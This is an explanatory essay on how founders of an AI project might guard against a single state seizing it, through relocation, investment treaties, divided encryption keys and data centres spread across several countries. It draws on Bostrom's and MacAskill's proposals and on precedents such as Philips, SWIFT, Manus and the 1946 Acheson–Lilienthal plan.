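# Structural hedges against a single state seizing an AI project

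## What a state would seize, and what a hedge can do

A structural hedge against seizure is an arrangement of places, legal status or cryptographic keys that the founders of an AI project make in advance so that no single state can easily take over the project. The idea comes from the debate about who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. A company close to building AGI would own something of great military and economic value. It would also have to build the system on some state's soil, with that state's electricity and under some state's law. There are three main kinds of hedge: choosing which countries host the company and its data centres, giving the project treaty immunities like those of international organisations, and dividing the keys that control the AI among several states.

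A project's host states are the countries where it has offices, staff or data centres, and there can be several. Its home state is the one under whose law the company exists. The United States is both the home state and a host state of OpenAI and Anthropic. A host state can send police to buildings on its territory, and the home state can give the company's directors legal orders, even about buildings in other countries.

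### The parts of a project

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. They are the most valuable part of an AI project and the easiest to take. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner may discover the theft late or never, and no court can be sure of recovering every copy.

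Compute, the chips and data centres on which models train and run, is the opposite case. Nobody can copy a data centre, and moving one means removing the machines and finding another site with enough power, so a state that controls the site also controls the compute.

Staff are harder to classify because only some of what they know is written down or in code, where it can be copied as easily as the weights. The rest is judgement about what to try next, which a state can get only by persuading or threatening people. This limits the value of stolen weights, since a state without the staff can run today's model but may struggle to train its successor. The limit would weaken if models began doing much of the research themselves.

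The two remaining parts are the keys and the legal entity. Keys are secret numbers that unlock encrypted weights or authorise commands to a data centre. They are even easier to copy than weights, but their owner can divide them among holders in different countries, so that a state has to win over or coerce several people outside its borders. The legal entity, with its contracts, patents and bank accounts, exists only because some state's law recognises it. Its owners can sometimes re-register it in another country, but until they do, its home state can change the laws that govern it.

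### Four acts of seizure

*Occupying the data centres* is the act most people picture. Police or soldiers can do it within hours, in full view. If the weights on the machines are encrypted and the keys are abroad, the state gains only the hardware, which it can still use to run or train another model.

*Copying the weights* requires access but no visible force. A state could use an insider, an intrusion, or a secret order to a cloud provider, and the company would keep operating as before.

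*Ordering the company or its staff to serve the state* changes who gives the instructions but leaves every asset in place. The American government came near to this kind of seizure in 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private firms' production. Days later he instead punished the company by designating it a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from military work.

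*Shutting the project down* gives the state nothing to use and takes the project away from everyone else. On 12 June 2026, for example, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), and Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. The directive didn't specify the security concern behind it. Anthropic understood the cause to be a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and disputed how serious the technique was. Few people would call this a seizure, but a state could carry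 out a hostile shutdown in the same way, by sending a letter that the company obeys the same day, without using soldiers.

### Five effects of a hedge

Few hedges make any of these acts impossible. What they can do falls under five heads.

- *Denial*: the state cannot get the thing at all, whatever it spends. This requires that some indispensable part lie beyond its reach and that it cannot rebuild that part.
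- *Delay*: the state gets it, but later. Models age fast, so a year's delay can take much of the value out of stolen weights. It helps less if the state has the staff and the compute too and simply carries on training.
- *Warning*: other states, investors or the public learn of the attempt while they can still respond. Warning is worth only as much as the response.
- *Raising the cost*: the state succeeds and pays for it in lost foreign assets, a broken treaty, frightened investors or departing engineers. This works on a government that does the sum beforehand. One that expects AGI to settle its rivalry with other powers may accept almost any price.
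- *Compensation*: a court or tribunal makes the state pay afterwards. Shareholders may be content with that. It is no comfort to anyone whose fear is that the state will use AGI to make itself unanswerable to courts.

A hedge can work well against one act by a state and not at all against another. Data centres in ten countries would make occupation much harder, but they would have helped Anthropic little in June, because the directive bound the company itself and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States.

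### Two proposals that combine the hedges

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build AGI while selling shares to investors worldwide. In his worked example, a listed American company accepts investment even from rival governments, with each country's share capped at perhaps 20%. The US government could still regulate the company and halt development until it met safety standards, but would give up the power to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

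Bostrom fears seizure by the host government, which in his example is the American one. An AGI company might earn enormous profits, become central to national security and employ few people, and voters might blame it for mass unemployment. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts, but an AGI company would have few jobs to spread. Bostrom thinks the protection must also convince rival states beforehand. If they expect Washington to confiscate their shares eventually, the shares give them no reason to hold back from racing or sabotage.

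In an appendix he lists measures to that end: public pledges, lobbying, treaties, overseas holding companies, data centres and weights kept abroad, a system of signed messages through which a group of states could halt American data centres, and share ownership wide enough that powerful people would lose money in a confiscation. He gives each a few sentences, as an idea to explore. Keeping assets abroad is meant to deter seizure, because a government that knows it would miss important assets may decide not to try. This argument is stronger for compute than for weights, since the government would need only one complete copy of the weights on American soil to run the model.

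William MacAskill, also a philosopher, fears instead that a single country could control superintelligence and become a world dictatorship. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he proposes that a coalition of democracies build AGI together. He argues that each member will fear being disempowered by the others and will insist on checks. He adds that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so it is safer to rely on the median leader of a group than on any single leader.

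The model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network, with member states as shareholders. It lasted in that form until it was privatised in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. MacAskill's version has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire existing companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

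MacAskill says several features exist "to guard against defection by the US", meaning the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Half the compute would be in other founding states, leaders of all the founders would have access to off-switches, and the weights would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them. The voting rule needs as much care as the hardware, because companies may buy up to 23% of the equity but get no votes. If they bought all 23%, and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise from 52% to 52/77, or about 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The founders' separate consent would then be the only check left on major decisions, and the draft treaty at the end of the Forethought note omits that requirement.

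MacAskill would probably not be surprised by such a gap. He calls the specifics almost certainly off-base, says he does not currently plan to pursue this line of research, and worries about bureaucracy and about the project itself concentrating power. Bostrom doubts that an international project could be set up quickly, or that it could keep its secrets with staff from many countries, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection. Bostrom prefers property law because it is old and tested, but the state he wants to restrain also writes that law. The two men also need different things from a hedge. Compensation would partly reassure the investors Bostrom has in mind, but it would not help prevent the dictatorship that worries MacAskill.

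### The case for letting the state take control

American politicians are now discussing state ownership of AI companies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to an American sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). On 28 September Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the leading laboratories, but when asked about taking shares in them he answered "I might" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).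 Both Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company. A 5% stake that a company offers freely falls far short of seizure, and it gives the state neither the model weights nor command over staff.

Some people want the state to go much further. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. Voters did not elect the executives who write a company's rules and cannot remove them. The Pentagon takes the narrower position that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The Justice Department also raised the concern that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation.

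The courts have split on how far such worries justify action against the company. In August, a California judge ruled that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation for criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A government could make the same argument about a structural hedge, because an off-switch in foreign hands can disable a system that the army may depend on, whatever the motives of the people who installed it.

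Bostrom replies that a nationalised American project would shut out the 95.8% of humanity who are not American, and that even Americans might not control it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman, as vice-president, did not. He also compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. The worldwide figure would be about 0.96 if Americans alone owned the project in equal parts, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership. The point about secrecy is strong. An American with no savings may vote but owns no shares, so the Gini comparison is weaker because it treats votes and shares as the same kind of thing.

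His reply does not change the fact that a hedge cannot distinguish a legitimate seizure from an illegitimate one. A divided key would stop a legislature that had debated the seizure for a year and won an election on it, just as it would stop a president planning a coup. Much therefore depends on which government powers the hedge leaves intact. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls for licensing, independent testing and legal authority to halt dangerous development, arguing that nobody can pay for a catastrophe after the fact. Bostrom's scheme rules out what Ackerman wants but allows all of these measures, as long as the foreign keyholders do not use their switch to resist ordinary regulation.

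## Moving the company, its owners or its data centres abroad

The simplest structural hedge is to move all or part of the project to a place the threatening state has trouble reaching. A company can move its legal seat, machines, people or owners, and each move takes away a different part of the state's power over it. But states usually have several ways of reaching a company, so if it closes off one, another may work just as well.

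### Four hooks

A *jurisdictional hook* is a legal ground for a government to claim authority over something otherwise outside its power. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two that international law recognises. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its soil and over acts elsewhere with substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. In practice, a state can reach an AI project in four ways.

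- *Territory.* A host state can take the machines on its soil or cut off their electricity.
- *Incorporation.* The home state's power over a company extends to what the company controls abroad. In 2018, while Microsoft was fighting an American warrant for emails stored in Dublin, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which obliges American providers to hand over data they control in any country. China has comparable laws for its own companies.
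- *People.* A state can arrest anyone on its soil or stop them leaving, and it can also bind its citizens abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, whoever employed them. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.
- *Suppliers.* A state can order a supplier to stop selling. American rules cover many chips that Taiwanese factories make to American designs, so Washington has some influence over a data centre that no American owns, runs or works in. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had information about the chips.

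The US government can legally order an American company to hand over a file stored in Norway, but it enforces the order by threatening the directors, bank accounts and contracts within its reach. A company with nothing left in America could ignore the order. The protection each move offers therefore depends heavily on what it leaves behind.

### Moving the legal seat

A company moves its legal seat by re-registering under another state's law. The old home state can then no longer change the rules on who appoints the directors or dissolve the company by statute, but the buildings, machines and staff stay where they were.

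Philips, the Dutch electronics maker, moved its legal seat to the Caribbean island of Curaçao when Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. A law passed that spring allowed Dutch companies to move their seats to the kingdom's overseas territories. Philips had also put its American business in a trust. Most of the top managers escaped and ran the foreign business from the United States, while Frits Philips, a founder's son, stayed in Eindhoven.

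The move helped protect the part of Philips outside the Netherlands. Allied governments froze or confiscated the property of companies under German control. Curaçao still answered to the Dutch government in exile, so a company registered there could argue that the Germans did not control it. The move did not protect the factories in Eindhoven. German administrators ran them to supply the German war effort, and British bombers attacked them in December 1942.

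The same move would probably protect an AI company less than it protected Philips. The Germans held the Philips works in Eindhoven but not those abroad, whereas a state that seized one copy of a model's weights would have the whole model. Philips also had its own government's help, because the Dutch parliament had passed the law to let companies escape an invader. An American AI company trying to escape its own government would need that government to at least tolerate the move.

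### Moving the machines

Moving data centres out of a state removes its territorial jurisdiction over whatever they hold. The best-known test involved SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In 2001 it stored copies of its messages at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September, the US Treasury served subpoenas on the Virginia centre, and SWIFT handed over data that included payments between European banks. Newspapers first reported this in June 2006.

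SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland, and from about the start of 2010 it kept messages between European banks in Europe. The Treasury could no longer subpoena them in Virginia, so the United States asked the European Union for them. The European Parliament voted down a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one in July. The Treasury now sends its requests to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks them against the agreement before SWIFT supplies the data.

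The United States still gets European data, but it had to negotiate in public and accept limits on what it could search for. Europe won those limits because it was large enough to refuse and because the Treasury needed new messages every month. Neither condition would necessarily hold for an AI project. A state that wants model weights needs to get them only once, and the host then has nothing left to withhold.

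SWIFT ran its own data centres, but an AI company that moves abroad may rent machines from a cloud provider, which has its own home state. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They searched public sources on 193 countries up to the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, some only planned, worth $360 billion in total. For each project they looked for an operator, a company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it. Chip counts are public for few projects, so they used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

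American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share of the value was 56%. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5% of the total value, and operators from the project's own country 11%. The researchers found no operator for another 36%. The American share is about 75% of the value whose operator is known. Its share of the total value would be 48% if Americans ran none of the projects without a known operator, and 84% if they ran all of them.

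Richardson and colleagues then combined this with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding the American-run share of the rest gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76% of world capacity that Washington could claim authority over, and about 80% for AI data centres. These estimates are rough, as the researchers say. Synergy counted hyperscale (very large) data centres, while the 775 projects come in all sizes. The standard search query was about "sovereign compute projects", which may have turned up too many government schemes. There was also little information on China, and American firms probably run little there, so the true American share could be lower.

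Still, the errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion for a company that moves its models from Virginia to an American provider's site in Frankfurt. The move adds German jurisdiction without removing American jurisdiction. A company that wanted to avoid American operators would have some choice. The researchers found over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, though the chips in them would probably still be American designs.

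### Moving the people

Manus moved nearly everything out of China, where it had developed its first products. The company makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as building a website with little supervision. Lim (2026) recounts in *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* that it took money from an American venture firm in April 2025, then moved its headquarters and reportedly its core team to Singapore and shed its staff in China. It also stopped offering its services in China, according to media reports cited in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more.

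In January 2026 the Chinese government began reviewing whether the sale complied with its export control and foreign investment rules. In March it summoned two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing and did not let them leave China, according to a Financial Times report that Lim cites. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency announced that regulators had prohibited the foreign investment and that the parties must cancel the sale.

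Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law, but unwound it anyway. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founding team still in charge.

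The Chinese government barred Meta from owning Manus, even though Manus had moved to another country the year before. This is a lesser power than taking over the company, which the government didn't do. Manus had brought its technology from China, and its founders were within the government's reach once they had travelled to Beijing. Meta sells billions of dollars of advertising a year to Chinese companies and may not have wanted to risk defying the government.

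A company that had been abroad for twenty years, with local staff and locally developed technology, would be harder for its original home state to bring back under its control. An American laboratory that moved next year would be more like Manus. Many of its researchers would be American citizens with houses and relatives in California, and its models would have been developed there.

### Moving the owners

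A project can also leave its staff and machines in place and put the company under a foreign holding company. The overseas holding companies on Bostrom's list would own some of an AGI company's intellectual property, much as oil and mining multinationals use legal structures to protect themselves in unstable countries. The state's police and courts can still reach everything they could before, but the owners gain a right to sue under an investment treaty.

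Investment treaties let an investor from one member state bring a claim against another before an international tribunal, instead of relying on that state's own courts. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* reports 2,660 investment agreements in force. An American company owned by Americans has no such claim against the United States, but a parent company in a treaty country might. According to White & Case's *Server wars*, most treaties cover shares held indirectly through a chain of subsidiaries, so investors can usually find a structure that works. Lenders may have claims of their own where the treaty covers debt. Some caution is warranted because White & Case sells this kind of advice.

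Investment treaty protection is harder to arrange against the United States than against many other countries. The United States has no treaty providing for investor arbitration with the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Ireland or Switzerland, where holding companies are often based, though it does have one with Singapore. Its model treaty also allows it to refuse protection to a company that Americans own or control if the company has no substantial business in the other country. An American-owned parent company registered in Singapore would therefore need to do real business there.

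Treaties require compensation for *expropriation*, even when it is indirect, for example when a state arbitrarily revokes a permit without which the investment is worthless. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a client note from another law firm, gives the example of Bear Creek, a Canadian mining company. After local protests, Peru revoked the decree that the company's silver project depended on, and a tribunal found that this was an indirect expropriation.

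This definition fits some seizures of an AI project better than others. Nationalising the company or permanently occupying its data centres would clearly count. Secretly copying the weights might not, because the company would still have its model, customers and revenue, and the owners would have trouble showing that their investment had lost most of its value. The American directive that took Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks would also be a weak case. Investors can also claim for unfair or discriminatory treatment. They still have to show a loss, but it can be smaller.

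A larger obstacle is that many modern treaties exempt measures a state takes to protect its essential security. Under some of them a tribunal can examine whether the exemption applies, while others are *self-judging*, meaning that the state largely decides for itself. The American model treaty of 2012 is self-judging and exempts measures that a state "considers necessary" for its security. A government taking over an AGI company would almost certainly say that it was acting for national security, and many people would agree. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is testing a security argument in a claim it brought against Sweden in January 2022 for excluding its equipment from the 5G network. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists the case as pending.

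The owners must also set up the structure before a dispute is foreseeable, or the tribunal may dismiss their claim as an abuse of process. The Australian government announced plain packaging for cigarettes in April 2010, Philip Morris put its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary in February 2011, and a tribunal threw out the subsidiary's claim in 2015 on this ground. A general worry that governments may one day want AGI probably doesn't make a dispute foreseeable, but a bill in Congress to take over a named company would. The owners of American laboratories can't be sure whether this year's talk of government stakes is specific enough.

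An investor who clears all these hurdles usually wins money, years later, and tribunals rarely order a state to return what it seized. When Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants early, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion, and in March 2021 Germany settled for €1.425 billion, about a third. A study by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, covered its awards up to the end of 2021 and found that states paid voluntarily or settled in about 90% of damages awards with a known outcome. If a state refuses to pay, the investor has to find property that the state owns abroad and uses commercially, since embassies and warships are immune.

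The precedent closest to an AGI seizure is less encouraging than that average. Russia broke up the oil company Yukos in the 2000s. Its main shareholders, holding companies in Cyprus and on the Isle of Man that were largely controlled by Russians, brought treaty claims as foreign investors and won more than $50 billion in 2014. Russia refused to pay, and the shareholders have pursued its assets through foreign courts since then.

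### Whether the home state lets the project go

Sending weights to a server in another country is an export, and the home state can forbid it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply, but the government kept its power to control exports. It used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, and it could also use them to stop a company from sending a model to Zurich.

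Bostrom lists other tools that the American government already has. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block a foreign investor from gaining control of an American company, or cap the investor's share and restrict its votes and access to information. Arms-export rules can limit what a company tells foreigners. A company building a new data centre abroad may also need an American licence for the chips.

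A government would have respectable reasons to use these powers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out the American case for caution: foreign intelligence services could steal weights, host governments could compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and a country that hosts a large share of American compute would gain leverage in a diplomatic dispute. Bostrom suggests keeping assets abroad in the hope that host countries would have this leverage. A security official and a founder who fears nationalisation could therefore agree on the facts about an overseas data centre and still disagree about whether to build it.

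The US government still lets American companies put data centres abroad when it sees an advantage in it. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have cheap energy and a great deal of money. Permission is easiest to get while officials think of AI as an ordinary export industry, and hardest once they think of it as a weapon, which is also when a company is most likely to want to leave. The treaty rules on restructuring also favour moving early, so a founder has to pay for any of these moves years before knowing whether it was needed.

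### What the new host can and cannot do

A friendly small country may still be unable to protect the project from other states. Curaçao was a safe legal home for Philips partly because British and later American troops guarded the island. In the Manus case, the company had its headquarters in Singapore, but the decisive order came from Beijing.

Data centres are also exposed to open attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf, hitting two in the United Arab Emirates directly and striking close to one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran treated Amazon as an American company even though these data centres were in other countries.

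An agreement with the host country can't guarantee a data centre's physical safety. Brookings points out that an attacker can stop a data centre by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, without destroying the chips. Building underground or installing air defences is expensive and may not protect the site against repeated swarms of cheap drones.

The investment treaties help little with such an attack. Article 4 of the treaty between the United States and Bahrain obliges Bahrain to pay if its own forces requisition an investment, or destroy it when the situation did not require it. If Iran does the damage, Bahrain has to compensate Amazon only if it compensates other investors. Amazon lacks even that protection in the Emirates because, as Leeds Beckett University notes, the United States has no investment treaty with them.

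The new host country could also seize the project. Bostrom counts this possibility as part of the design. If the United States broke its promises to foreign shareholders, other governments could, as a last resort, take the data centres on their own soil. They could also do so for other reasons, and their bargaining position improves once the company has invested in a building it can't move.

The Nexperia case shows that even a stable democracy may take power over a foreign-owned company's decisions. Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and other products, has its headquarters in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and belongs to a Chinese company, Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because he feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. Court papers later showed that American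 officials had told the Dutch government that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company was to escape American export restrictions. Days after the minister's order, China stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which finished much of the company's output, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The minister suspended his order in November. The factory in China was Wingtech's best protection against the Dutch government, and a company gets that kind of protection only by having important sites in several states.

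## Spreading data centres across several states

Dispersal means placing a project's data centres in several states so that no single state holds all of them. The fullest argument for it comes from early nuclear policy. In January 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned electricity company, led the board of consultants that drafted the plan. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

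### The siting argument of 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own every plant that could make material for bombs. Each plant would still be on some country's soil, and the report judged that the Authority could not hold it against that country's army, because a United Nations guard would be little more than a token.

The consultants therefore wanted the Authority's charter to spread similar plants and stockpiles over several countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have their own, so that "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". Everyone would also notice the seizure immediately. The consultants estimated that the seizing country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war, which would give the others time to prepare. To keep the delay long,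 they wanted small stockpiles, plants designed to pose as little danger as possible, and nuclear material kept in forms unsuitable for bombs.

Dispersal of this kind provides warning and delay, but it does not stop a state from seizing the plant on its own soil. It also works only once plants exist in other states. In 1946 all the large atomic plants were in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured readers that some facilities would remain there throughout the transition to international control, so the country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed. This was a good argument for American readers, but it gave the Soviet Union little reason to accept the plan.

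Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the worldwide distribution of plants, but Baruch was less confident that it would delay a country for long. He thought that a country might build a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted seizures to be punished swiftly, with no veto for the five permanent members of the Security Council.

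Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and he rejected any weakening of the veto. Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov paid close attention to the Soviet position but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test. The two sides disagreed mainly over the veto and the order of disarmament, and no government ever tried spreading the plants, so the plan's failure is weak evidence against spreading them.

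### Two versions for AI

Bostrom would place a significant portion of an AGI company's data centres in several countries, as far as security allows, though he does not name a fraction. He suggests that foreign governments could take over the local sites if Washington broke its promises. This is close to the reasoning of 1946, because each host would still have the data centres on its own territory.

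In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the United States would host half the compute, partly to persuade it to join and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and the supply is easier to expand. If the eight other founders divided the remaining half equally, each would have 6.25% of the compute, an eighth of the American share. All eight would have to act together to match the United States, so an American government planning to defect would have good reason to win over one or two of them beforehand.

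The half-and-half split also covers only the project's own machines. An American government that had seized the project's data centres could requisition commercial ones too. The United States has more than half of the world's computing capacity, by the estimate that Richardson and colleagues used. Having already broken the treaty, the government would be unlikely to obey its ban on frontier training outside the project. Dispersal would constrain a small host much more, because most of the world's chips would be out of its reach.

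### Where the atomic comparison breaks down

The 1946 argument applies better to data centres than to model weights. Nobody could copy a plutonium plant or seize one unnoticed, and a state that seized one would still have needed about a year to make a useful number of bombs. By contrast, a state can copy weights secretly and use them the same day.

If ten states each host a complete, readable copy of the model, dispersal doesn't prevent any of them from taking it. It may still prevent one of them from becoming the only state with the model. The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed spreading nuclear plants across countries for roughly this reason. The balance of power would then depend on compute, since a state with more chips can run more copies and train the next model sooner.

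The founders could instead ensure that no host has a usable copy of the model, for example by encrypting the weights and dividing the keys among several states. A state that seized its data centre would then get only the chips. But if the other states could not assemble enough keys without the defecting state, they would be unable to run the model either. Giving every host a working model for emergencies means accepting the risk that any of them could take it.

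### What chips are worth without the weights

Suppose that the encryption holds and a state seizes only data centres. It can train a replacement model, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how long that would take:

retraining time = original time ÷ (share of compute seized × efficiency gain since)

The state's share of compute is relative to what the project used for the original run. The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods and data have since reduced the compute needed for the same result. If the original run took three months and the state has half the compute, repeating it with the old methods takes 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the gain over half a year is √3, or about 1.73, and the run takes 3 ÷ (0.5 × 1.73), or about three and a half months. These figures are only illustrative.

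The answer depends heavily on the yearly gain, which researchers do not know well. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an older study of 231 models by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about three times a year from the falling prices of open models, but those are prices for running models, not training them.

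In a more recent survey, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho warns against settling on threefold or any other single figure. His best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies this range to the same three-month run, with half the compute and a seizure six months later.

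| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after six months | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 months |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 4.2 months |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 3.5 months |
| 10 times | 3.16 | 1.9 months |
| 50 times | 7.07 | 0.8 months |

A state retraining a model would be trying to match a capability level that someone else had already reached, and the compute needed may fall faster in that case. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score. At a 60-fold reduction per year, the example run would take about three and a half weeks. The 60-fold estimate relies on subjective weights for different capability levels, so it is less certain than its precision suggests.

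Laboratories also use much of their compute for experiments and serving customers. If the original run used only a third of the chips, a state that seized half of all the project's chips would have 1.5 times as much compute as that run used. With the 1.73-fold gain, it could repeat the run in about five weeks.

The actual time would be longer, because the formula leaves out failed runs, the assembly of training data and the weeks needed to get encrypted or sabotaged machines working. It also assumes that the state has the improved methods. Ho thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better data, so a project that encrypts its weights but leaves its data sets and training code readable would give away a large part of the gain.

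A state may have gained some of the model's abilities before the seizure through *distillation*, which means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was a small model with narrow uses, and distillation may save less compute on a frontier system. Still, a government that had been an ordinary customer of the project could have collected many useful outputs.

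### When an open model will do

The state may not need to retrain a model. It could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on the seized chips the same day. The same organisation estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is a year old and based on benchmarks, which may overstate how capable open models are.

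If open models lag by three months, someone would already have published a rough equal of the six-month-old model in the example, so keeping its weights from the government would achieve almost nothing. Withholding weights is most useful when the model is newer than the lag, and becomes less useful as open developers catch up. The government's wait could be even shorter if it could buy or compel access to a rival American company's model.

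The case is different for a project with a large lead. MacAskill wants his project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place, while its members stop frontier training elsewhere. There might then be no recent open model and no rival company. A few months could also matter a lot if the project's AI was speeding up its own research. Encrypted weights might therefore give MacAskill's coalition a useful head start, even if they would give almost none to one of five competing companies.

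### Staff and know-how

Spreading data centres across several states does not protect the staff, because data centres need few people and most AI researchers work elsewhere. If the companies that MacAskill would hire, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, kept their present offices, many of their researchers would be in the United States even if half the chips were abroad.

Suppose a state seizes half the compute but no staff, and outsiders need three times as much compute as the project did to get the same result. The efficiency gain in the formula is then one third, so the three-month run takes 3 ÷ (0.5 × ⅓) = 18 months. With the staff and their latest methods, it would take three and a half months. Doubling the compute alone would only cut the 18 months to nine, so in this example the researchers save the state more time than a second set of data centres would.

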